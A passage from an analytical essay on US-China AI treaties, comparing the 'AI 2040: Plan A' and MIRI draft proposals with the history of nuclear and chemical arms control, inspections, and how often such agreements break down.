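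AI 2040: Plan A proposes that each country be able to destroy what the other has built since the deal. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. A strike could then destroy the machines without killing anyone or hitting either country's homeland. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government, which could shut the chips down by stopping the messages. Both countries would keep their older chips in storage, safe from this threat, so if the deal collapsed, they would return roughly to their positions before it.

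*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed deterrence by sabotage, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In Plan A, the US and Chinese governments go further and deliberately make their own data centres easy to destroy.

Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would carry out the threat to punish cheating. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from striking first because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing the other for cheating. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep their data centres.

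China would have a further reason to hesitate, because punishing American cheating would weaken it relative to the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20 percent and everyone else has 45 percent. After mutual destruction of data centres, only the stored chips would remain, leaving the United States with 80 percent and China with 8 percent. China's leaders would accept this only if they feared the race more than losing their data centres.

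The earlier payoff table, in which racing carried a 15 percent risk of losing C, shows how much fear this would take. If D is the harm to China from losing its data centres, and we ignore who would win the race, even a strike that removed the whole danger would be worthwhile only if 0.15C were greater than D. Davidson thinks D would be enormous, because to prevent a quick recovery the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would make up most of the physical economy by the 2030s.

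Enforcement could also come too late if an intelligence explosion could finish within a day and a government needed three days to confirm a violation and decide what to do. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone had checked it.

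*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that experts would probably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun, whereas radar can detect a missile launch and each nuclear power knows that the others can see it. Governments would also worry that a rival might use the weapon for other purposes. China might depend less on AI chips than the United States and decide that it would gain an advantage if both lost them, or an unstable American president might set off the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI.

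Other countries could also make the plan harder to carry out. Canadian voters would have to accept thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because Canada is an easy target. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz could not imagine them agreeing, but Mowshowitz thinks they would if the money were good enough. Davidson points out that if Europe caught up with the leaders and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could no longer stop a European project without China's help.

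### The decisions that the authors assume

AI 2040: Plan A assumes that American leaders will make good choices, but it portrays China and other countries as acting in their own interests and cheating when it benefits them. The AI Futures Project describes adopting the plan as a recommendation and what follows as a prediction.

*AI 2040: Plan A* depends heavily on the assumption that the United States would agree to a deal. In 2029 the United States has the better AI and most of the chips, so it gives up more than China does by agreeing to a tie. One of the authors acknowledged in his reply to *Is it Actually a Deal?* that the country falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal. The paper argues for China's consent but assumes American consent, which should be harder to get.

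American leaders also have to keep making good decisions for more than a decade. A president elected in 2028 would have to leave office by January 2037, so at least one successor would have to keep the deal until 2040. Alexander says AI 2040: Plan A explains this persistence partly by imagining trustworthy AI forecasters that show voters and politicians where each policy would lead. The forecasters might help, but they would arrive only after a president had made the first and hardest decision.

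A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that politicians would come to share Plan A's view of the problem, which would require them to believe by 2028 that superintelligence was coming and that any AI policy had to take account of China. The commenter thought a frightened government was more likely to seize the AI companies, which Plan A leaves in private hands, because seizure would be simpler to explain to voters and would have precedents in American law.

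AI 2040: Plan A does not always make clear which events it recommends and which it includes for realism, and Mowshowitz reports that many readers struggled to tell them apart. For example, the Consortium, the international body that runs the regime, makes sound decisions throughout the story, although China is one of its most powerful members and the plan does not assume that China is wise.

### Would China agree, and on what terms?

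AI 2040: Plan A gives two main reasons for China to accept. China's leaders would share many American fears about the speed of AI, including losing control of it. China would also be losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* questions the second reason. Its author puts the American lead at about eight months and is unsure whether it will grow, or whether a lead of that size would bring dominance. China is already ahead in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity generation. A government with that record might not believe it was about to become powerless, even if it was. One of the plan's authors conceded that if China caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would consent would be much weaker. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

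This reply is fair, but a change in the American lead that makes a deal more attractive to one government makes it less attractive to the other, and both must agree at the same time. The best chance of a deal may come when the two countries are roughly level and both are frightened, as in the trust dilemma. In September 2026 neither seemed to be at that point. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judged that the two countries were not ready to slow down, and Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, thought narrow cooperation was more likely than a sweeping agreement.

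The two governments would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Under Plan A, China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's before the deal to more than half in 2040, but Beijing might still object to being second. Davidson worries instead that China would gain too much. Because companies would publish their algorithms, China would nearly catch up in know-how as well as chips. If the deal then failed and the data centres were not destroyed, China would be much better placed to win the race. He fears that a Chinese victory could lead to a global dictatorship, although he thinks Plan A reduces the danger from AI itself by more than it increases this one.

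A larger share for China makes the deal safer for Beijing to join but leaves Washington at greater risk if the deal collapses, so it is hard to find a division that avoids both complaints. Economic growth would raise the same problem. Alexander notes that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore limits each country's economy to one doubling a year, and both governments would have to agree to this limit too.

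### Settling disputes

Governments would have to decide repeatedly how far to raise the ceiling and which techniques to allow. The scenario describes a dispute in 2031, after a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new abilities while people are using it. Chinese regulators find the technique acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it because safety tests before release would no longer show what a system could do later. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

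*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure. In the scenario, countries ban a practice when most of them consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout", so the stronger side tends to win. States usually sign agreements to avoid such contests, as members of the World Trade Organization did when they accepted its system for settling disputes. They would want rules even more if the alternative to agreement were the destruction of their data centres. The essay suggests that the omission may be deliberate, since any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing.

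One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and decided to leave it loose. He invited critics to propose a better system, and argued that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a response to each dispute. The critic answered that governments might refuse to join without clearer rules.

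The MIRI draft agreement has no tie-breaker either, because its council decides by consensus. But the larger training runs it permits can use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique stays forbidden while the council members argue. In Plan A's 2031 dispute, companies could apparently use continual learning until the two leaders agreed to ban it. Plan A could adopt MIRI's rule and forbid any technique until both countries had approved it. That would settle many disputes safely, but it would also let one government hold up progress everywhere.

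### The chances of adoption and survival

In late July 2026 the authors put the chance that governments would adopt Plan A, or something like it, at between 5 and 20 percent. Lawfare, introducing its interview with Kokotajlo, noted that he had changed his view of how likely adoption was since publication. He also gives a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out the plan. Together these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts Plan A and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo still recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

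The deal would have to last. Alexander's main reason for not simply stopping AI development is that the agreement could break down, as he says New START and the Iran nuclear deal did. He wants governments to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

The longer a deal has to last, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose that a deal has an even chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, and that the risk is the same every year. If r is the annual risk, then (1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.5, so r is about 6.7 percent. The deal would have a 47 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 without serious impairment, and a 25 percent chance of lasting the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* requires.

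The real risk would probably not be constant. It might jump after an election, and could rise through the 2030s as growing stocks of chips made cheating more rewarding. This is a problem for Plan A, which would let the pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment by 2040. At 6.7 percent a year, each extra five years would carry a 29 percent chance of breakdown, when a breakdown would be most dangerous.

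AI 2040: Plan A uses the same reasoning to argue against a complete shutdown of AI development, which it calls Plan S. The authors expect such an agreement to be unstable and hard to win support for. Still, one of them told a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. It could, for example, require them to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could act first without losing its whole lead, and China could see that the restraint was real before committing itself. But an American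 president would have to accept the economic and political downsides before knowing whether China would follow.

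## How fast, complete and lasting were the nuclear agreements?

Governments have negotiated over nuclear technology since 1945, and their agreements provide most of the evidence about whether rival states will accept each other's inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones for all other weapons since the Second World War.

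### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping nuclear energy peaceful. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons. A panel led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, drew up the American plan and took its main idea from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the panel wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to monopolize the nuclear industry. The authority would have owned every uranium mine and enrichment plant in the world (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2005).

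The panel chose ownership because it distrusted inspection. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts the panel's warning that inspectors could not keep the world safe while governments were otherwise free to exploit atomic energy. The MIRI draft agreement, by contrast, leaves most chips with their owners and relies on inspection.

Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. He added that violators would be sure to face punishment and that no country could veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with states banning nuclear weapons first and discussing checks afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet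 Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the proposals then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Each government thought the other's proposal would leave it exposed. Baruch's plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, while requiring the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

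A better timetable probably would not have saved the plan. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and they tested one in 1949.

The Soviet Union was losing in 1946 and chose to catch up, which counts against the argument in AI 2040: Plan A that China would accept an enforced tie because it was losing. Soviet leaders could reasonably expect to succeed, and getting the bomb four years late was not fatal. China's leaders would have more reason to accept a tie if they thought second place in AI would be permanent.

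The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft agreement would remove one of Gromyko's objections, but they would also remove the certainty of punishment that Baruch considered essential.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958. Baker quotes a diplomat from the later talks who thought serious negotiation began only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. States adopted the text of the NPT on 12 June 1968 and began signing it on 1 July, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, the day the United States and the Soviet Union ratified it. It took ten years to get from first proposal to signature and another 20 months to take effect.

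Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to admit inspectors. In return they receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many governments worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so nuclear powers volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspectors.

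More than 12,000 nuclear weapons still exist (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025), and many non-nuclear states think the five have broken their side of the bargain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said in May 2026 that the nuclear powers were wrong to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting their own.

The NPT let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty would let the United States and China keep building more powerful systems but forbid everyone else from doing so. The MIRI draft agreement and AI 2040: Plan A would restrict those two countries as well, so the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent.

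### Who joined, and when

Some of the countries most able to build a bomb joined the NPT late. The Dutch government's register of members, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, shows that Germany joined in 1975, Japan in 1976 and South Africa, which had by then secretly built nuclear weapons, in 1991. China and France joined in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. Argentina followed in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

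India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT requires only three months' notice of withdrawal, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft agreement.

The United Nations counts 191 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, still including North Korea. That is 98 percent of the world's 195 states, but only five of the nine states with nuclear weapons are undisputed members. As with the invented Convention on Large Training Runs, counting all states makes the treaty look more complete than it is.

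The NPT has done well by the standards of most treaties. The number of nuclear-armed states rose only from five to nine in almost 60 years, and the 2010s were the first decade since the Second World War without a new one, as Glaser notes in *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification* (2024). A treaty to prevent superintelligence would have failed as soon as anyone built one.

### How the inspectors work

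The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out the NPT's inspections, known as safeguards. Each state without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where, and its plant operators keep accounts of what comes in and goes out. Inspectors then visit to compare the accounts with the material on site. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched material in storage.

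The inspectors have to notice a theft before the thief can finish a bomb, so they visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. They look for losses of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, amounts the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. Baker reports that some critics think a bomb could need an eighth to a half as much.

For the most sensitive materials, the IAEA aims for at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion. Random checks make this possible without inspecting every item. If a state has tampered with 5 percent of the containers in a very large store, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the tampering is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 10 percent after 45 checks. Inspectors could sample the chips in a declared data centre in the same way.

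Inspections of declared sites cannot find material that a state has hidden elsewhere. The governments that designed the first full safeguards agreements in the early 1970s left this gap. Baker reports several explanations. Negotiators thought that most countries lacked the skill to build a complete nuclear industry in secret, and that spy agencies would notice and report any country that tried. They also doubted that governments would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

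### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and some of the work went on in adjacent buildings. Outsiders discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

The IAEA began using some powers it already had, such as swabbing for particles of nuclear material. To get wider access, it had to negotiate a new agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that adopt the protocol must report on more of their nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of equipment. They must also let inspectors take samples almost anywhere in the country.

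Each state has to accept the protocol separately. By 2021, 24 years after the IAEA's board approved it, 132 states had the protocol in force alongside a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear activities.

Baker cites a count of seven non-nuclear states that pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT. None acquired one while still a member, although Iraq came close and North Korea succeeded after leaving. The IAEA missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria when it had only the older agreements. The Additional Protocol has no known major failures, but few states have tested it. In Iran, inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

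The IAEA still depends mainly on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look for secret sites. Its inspectors can then confirm or dispel a suspicion more credibly than a rival's spies could. Governments checking an AI treaty would probably divide the work in the same way, but a rack of chips, once moved, leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors can detect.

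### The 2026 review conference

The NPT has been in force for 56 years. Its members agreed on 11 May 1995 to extend it indefinitely, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Its review conferences are normally held every five years, and the last three ended without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The most recent, in April and May 2026, lasted four weeks and went through four drafts.

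The last dispute was about Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on a passage criticising Iran. Iran rejected the passage and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia had blocked agreement at the 2022 review conference, and the United States had done so in 2015.

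The NPT's obligations and the IAEA's inspections continue despite these failures. They can survive long deadlocks because they do not depend on the review conference. Inspections of suspected sites under the MIRI draft agreement would be more vulnerable to deadlock because they need the Executive Council's consent.

### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

The NPT did little to limit the two largest arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited them through separate treaties, which are a better guide to how two leading rivals might restrain each other. The table also includes the Iran deal, which involved more than two countries and was not a formal treaty.

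| Agreement | Talks | In effect | On-site inspection | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1969–1972 | 1972–2002 | None | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1981–1987, with a break | 1988–2019 | About 850 inspections, ending in 2001 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1982–1991 | 1994–2009 | More than 1,100 inspections | It expired |
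| New START | 2009–2010 | 2011–2026 | Up to 18 inspections a year until 2020 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired three years later |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2013–2015 | From 2016 | Continuous IAEA monitoring | The United States left in 2018, and Iran then stopped complying |

The ABM Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it feared spying, so each country relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, which negotiators call national technical means. The early treaties limited things large enough for satellites to see and count, such as missile sites.

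The two countries first accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty, which required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed almost 2,700. Each country also posted up to 30 monitors outside one of the other's missile factories. At Votkinsk in Russia, American monitors used an X-ray machine to check that the factory was shipping only permitted missiles. This is a useful precedent for posting foreign monitors at chip factories, although chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

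START I extended inspections to long-range missiles and set out the procedures in a 74-page protocol. New START had two types of inspection instead of twelve. Its inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Engineers who want to check AI chips without revealing a company's code face a similar problem, but verifying what a chip has been doing is harder than counting covered warheads.

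These inspectors visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies. They also had no access to most warheads in storage. *Nuclear Arms Control in the First Year of the Second Trump Administration* (Ifft, 2026) points out that no treaty has ever limited the number or location of stored warheads. During President Trump's first term, American and Russian negotiators tentatively agreed to freeze their entire stockpiles for a year, but they could not agree on how to verify the freeze. The MIRI draft agreement and AI 2040: Plan A both aim to account for nearly every advanced chip, including those in storage, which is much higher coverage than the United States and Russia ever achieved with warheads.

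### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty had been in force for 26 years when the United States accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile. Mayhew and colleagues think the two governments failed to make full use of their joint commission for settling such disputes. They argue that negotiators should raise suspicions early and in private, because governments find it harder to change position once a dispute becomes public.

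New START was legally in force for 15 years, but inspections took place for only nine of them. The United States and Russia paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Both governments said they would keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but by January 2025 the United States was worried about whether Russia was doing so and could not send inspectors to check.

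New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally, and the United States had not replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. President Trump said he wanted experts to work on a better treaty, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration* (2026) that the two largest nuclear arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in over half a century.

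China had made a successor treaty harder to negotiate. It was rapidly building up its nuclear forces, and the first Trump administration wanted it to join the talks. Ifft says that China refused, arguing that its arsenal was still smaller than the American and Russian ones. This is further evidence that a country in second or third place may prefer to catch up rather than accept limits. It also suggests that an AI deal between the United States and China could weaken if another country became a serious competitor.

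### The Iran deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government had been hiding nuclear work. The IAEA found Iran in violation of its obligations, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) did not agree on a settlement until 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections, and had to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. In exchange, the other countries lifted sanctions.

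The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but the United States still left in 2018, under a new president who objected that it did not restrict Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran began to exceed the limits as American sanctions tightened, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

Governments withdrew from or suspended four of the five agreements in the table, in about 90 years of combined operation up to those points. This suggests that such agreements break down at a rate of roughly 4.4 percent a year. An agreement would then have a 61 percent chance of lasting the 11 years that *AI 2040: Plan A* needs, and a 40 percent chance of lasting the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*. The earlier assumption, that an agreement had an even chance of breaking down within ten years, gave 47 and 25 percent.

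Five agreements are a very small sample, and they exclude failures such as START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993 but never brought into force. The United States was responsible for three of the four breaks, although it blamed Russian cheating for one. This record gives little reason to assume that successive American presidents would keep a deal with China.

### The Uppsala verification scores

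It might seem natural for governments to insist on the strongest checks for the most dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this idea at Uppsala University by scoring the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of verification methods | 2.0 |
| How much inspectors can see | 2.0 |
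| Whether inspections start automatically, or a state can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Whether the inspectors are independent of the parties | Lower |
| Provisions for satellites and other national technical means | Lower |

START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the Iran deal (48.82). Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, scored only 18.82. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other's territory, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons.

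Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow had similar arsenals, so they had equal reason to demand inspections and equal power to insist on them. Agreements among many countries tended to have weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

This explanation is plausible, but the Iran deal does not fit it well. Iran was much weaker than the six powers it negotiated with, and it accepted intrusive inspections partly to escape sanctions. Pressure on a weaker state may be another route to strong verification. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, although their online tool lets readers try others. The scores measure what an agreement allows rather than what happens under it, so New START ranks second even though it had no inspections in its last years.

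If symmetry matters, the MIRI draft agreement and AI 2040: Plan A are right to start with the United States and China rather than with a treaty among 190 countries. But the two countries are far from equal in compute, and China might struggle to get the access it wanted to American data centres.

Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept fairly light checks on AI, such as reporting requirements and reviews that start when a model crosses a threshold. They think deep access to AI systems and training data, which both plans depend on, would be much harder to obtain.

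### What Baker's study offers AI negotiators

Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, is more hopeful. He concluded that verifying compliance with rules on training AI systems with very large numbers of specialised chips need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors had already managed, provided that governments prepared in two ways.

Governments would first need a secure, affordable way to check chips without exposing private data. Baker thinks the remaining worries about secrecy would then be manageable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so governments might also agree to disclose the locations of data centres. He estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

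Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, then inspected all declared nuclear sites and, after Iraq, began to look for secret ones. Inspectors could start taking swabs quite quickly because their existing powers allowed it, whereas the Additional Protocol needed new consent from each state. Negotiators of an AI treaty could save years by giving inspectors broad powers from the start, even if inspectors used only a few of them at first.

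Baker's conclusion applies to large data centres and assumes that ordinary consumer chips will not offer a way around the rules, so it gives much less support to the MIRI draft agreement's plan to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The gradual approach he recommends was also slow. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards system in 1961 and the Additional Protocol only 36 years later, prompted by the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

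In a later comparison of five international security arrangements, Wasil and colleagues stress that an AI agreement would need technical experts who could change the rules as the technology developed. They also recommend sharing the benefits of safe AI with countries that join, as the IAEA does with peaceful nuclear technology.

Because Russia now opposes intrusive inspections, Morić and Korda propose verifying nuclear limits by satellite instead of with inspectors. Governments would open missile silos when satellites pass overhead and mark their bombers with codes that cameras can read from space. If China or the United States refused to admit inspectors, negotiators could similarly use satellites to find and measure large data centres. But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so governments would still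 need the monitoring equipment that Baker put first on his list.

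## How fast and complete was the ban on chemical weapons, and what happened without inspections?

As with a data centre, it is hard to tell from outside what a chemical factory is doing, and it could be making either pesticide or nerve gas. Governments took decades to agree on inspections that would let them find out. They banned biological weapons much sooner by leaving out inspections, and the Soviet Union then cheated on an enormous scale.

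### A ban on use alone

In the First World War, armies filled shells with commercial chemicals such as chlorine and phosgene. These weapons killed nearly 100,000 people, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a history by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, five powers agreed to ban gas warfare, but the treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

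States signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. It had 146 members by April 2025. The protocol banned using chemical and biological weapons in war, but members could still develop, make and store them. Many governments also reserved the right to use gas against non-members, or against any country that used it first. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

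Delegates at the League of Nations had already seen why a ban on production would be harder. In 1920 the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could stop the use of gas without stopping its manufacture, which would be harder to control than the manufacture of guns. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, suggested that scientists publish all their research on war gases, so that no country would gain from a secret weapon. AI 2040: Plan A similarly relies on openness.

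All the major powers in the Second World War expected large-scale gas attacks, but none took place on European battlefields, and historians still debate why, according to OPCW (2020). Fear of retaliation may be one reason. It did not protect people who could not retaliate in kind, such as the prisoners the Nazis gassed or the Iranians Iraq attacked in the 1980s.

A ban only on use would be a poor model for AI. Countries stored nerve gas for decades without releasing it, but the MIRI draft agreement warns that a superintelligence could escape human control as soon as someone built it.

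### From the Geneva agenda to a treaty in force

Negotiators in Geneva put chemical weapons on their agenda in 1968. The treaty they eventually produced, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), bans development, production and storage as well as use. The dates below come from UNODA and the *CWC timeline* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Stage | Dates | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
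| From a place on the agenda to a dedicated working group | August 1968 – March 1980 | 11½ years |
| From the working group to an agreed text | March 1980 – September 1992 | 12½ years |
| From the text to the opening for signature | September 1992 – January 1993 | 4 months |
| From signature to entry into force | January 1993 – April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| From entry into force to the destruction of the last declared weapon | April 1997 – July 2023 | 26 years |

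It took almost 29 years to bring the ban into force and almost 55 to finish destroying the weapons that members had declared.

Inspection was a major obstacle to a ban. In 1983 the United States demanded international inspectors at weapons stores and chemical plants, and invited other delegations to a site in Utah to see how inspections might work. The Soviet Union declined to come. When Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in April 1984, the Soviet Union dismissed it immediately. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted short-notice inspections that no country could refuse.

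That reversal took little more than three years. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), who worked on arms control for the British government from 1985, partly credits the end of the Cold War for the treaty. Negotiators based the final text on the American draft that Moscow had rejected, which is a point in favour of writing an AI agreement before governments want one, as MIRI has done. But after the Soviet concession, they still needed five years to agree on the wording.

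The CWC then needed 65 ratifications to take effect. In the first two days 130 states signed, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, but the 65th ratification did not come until late 1996. The US Senate received the treaty in November 1993, and the United States ratified it only four days before it took effect. A preparatory commission used these years to finish the detailed rules and build the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The MIRI draft agreement would allow 120 days after entry into force to find nearly all the world's AI chips, so its inspectorate would also have to exist before the agreement took effect.

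### Checking an industry with lawful customers

The CWC defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. It covers any toxic chemical, including ones not yet discovered, unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Walker considers this one of the negotiators' main achievements, because the ban does not go out of date when chemists invent new chemicals.

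The CWC also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to help inspectors know where to look. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 includes chemicals such as phosgene that factories use in bulk. Chlorine is too common to be listed, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

An AI treaty could work the same way, by banning superintelligence in general and using compute thresholds to direct the inspectors. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website already forbids superintelligence "by any means". A developer who built it below the threshold would then be breaking the law, although inspectors might not notice.

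Members of the CWC declare the relevant chemicals and plants each year. OPCW inspectors compare these declarations with trade and factory records, visit sites and take samples. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes equivalents for AI, including chips that report how much they have been used, cloud companies' records of their customers, and audits of large data centres.

Chemical inspectors can take samples, and a laboratory can identify sarin in them, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal verification tools do not exist yet, but think physical access to data centres can often replace them. Their argument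 is more convincing for limits on the size of training runs than for limits on what an AI system can do.

A CWC member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. The suspected country may get as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The MIRI draft agreement reverses this rule by requiring both the United States and China to approve an inspection. Its earlier version, on the If Anyone Builds It website, required only a majority of a 15-member council, so a suspect would find inspections much harder to block.

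No country has ever used the CWC's challenge inspection procedure, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Governments probably hesitate because an open accusation is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that found nothing would help a guilty country claim innocence. The power to demand an inspection may still discourage some cheating. But the MIRI draft agreement allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country per year, and the history of the CWC gives no reason to expect governments to request close to that many.

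### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

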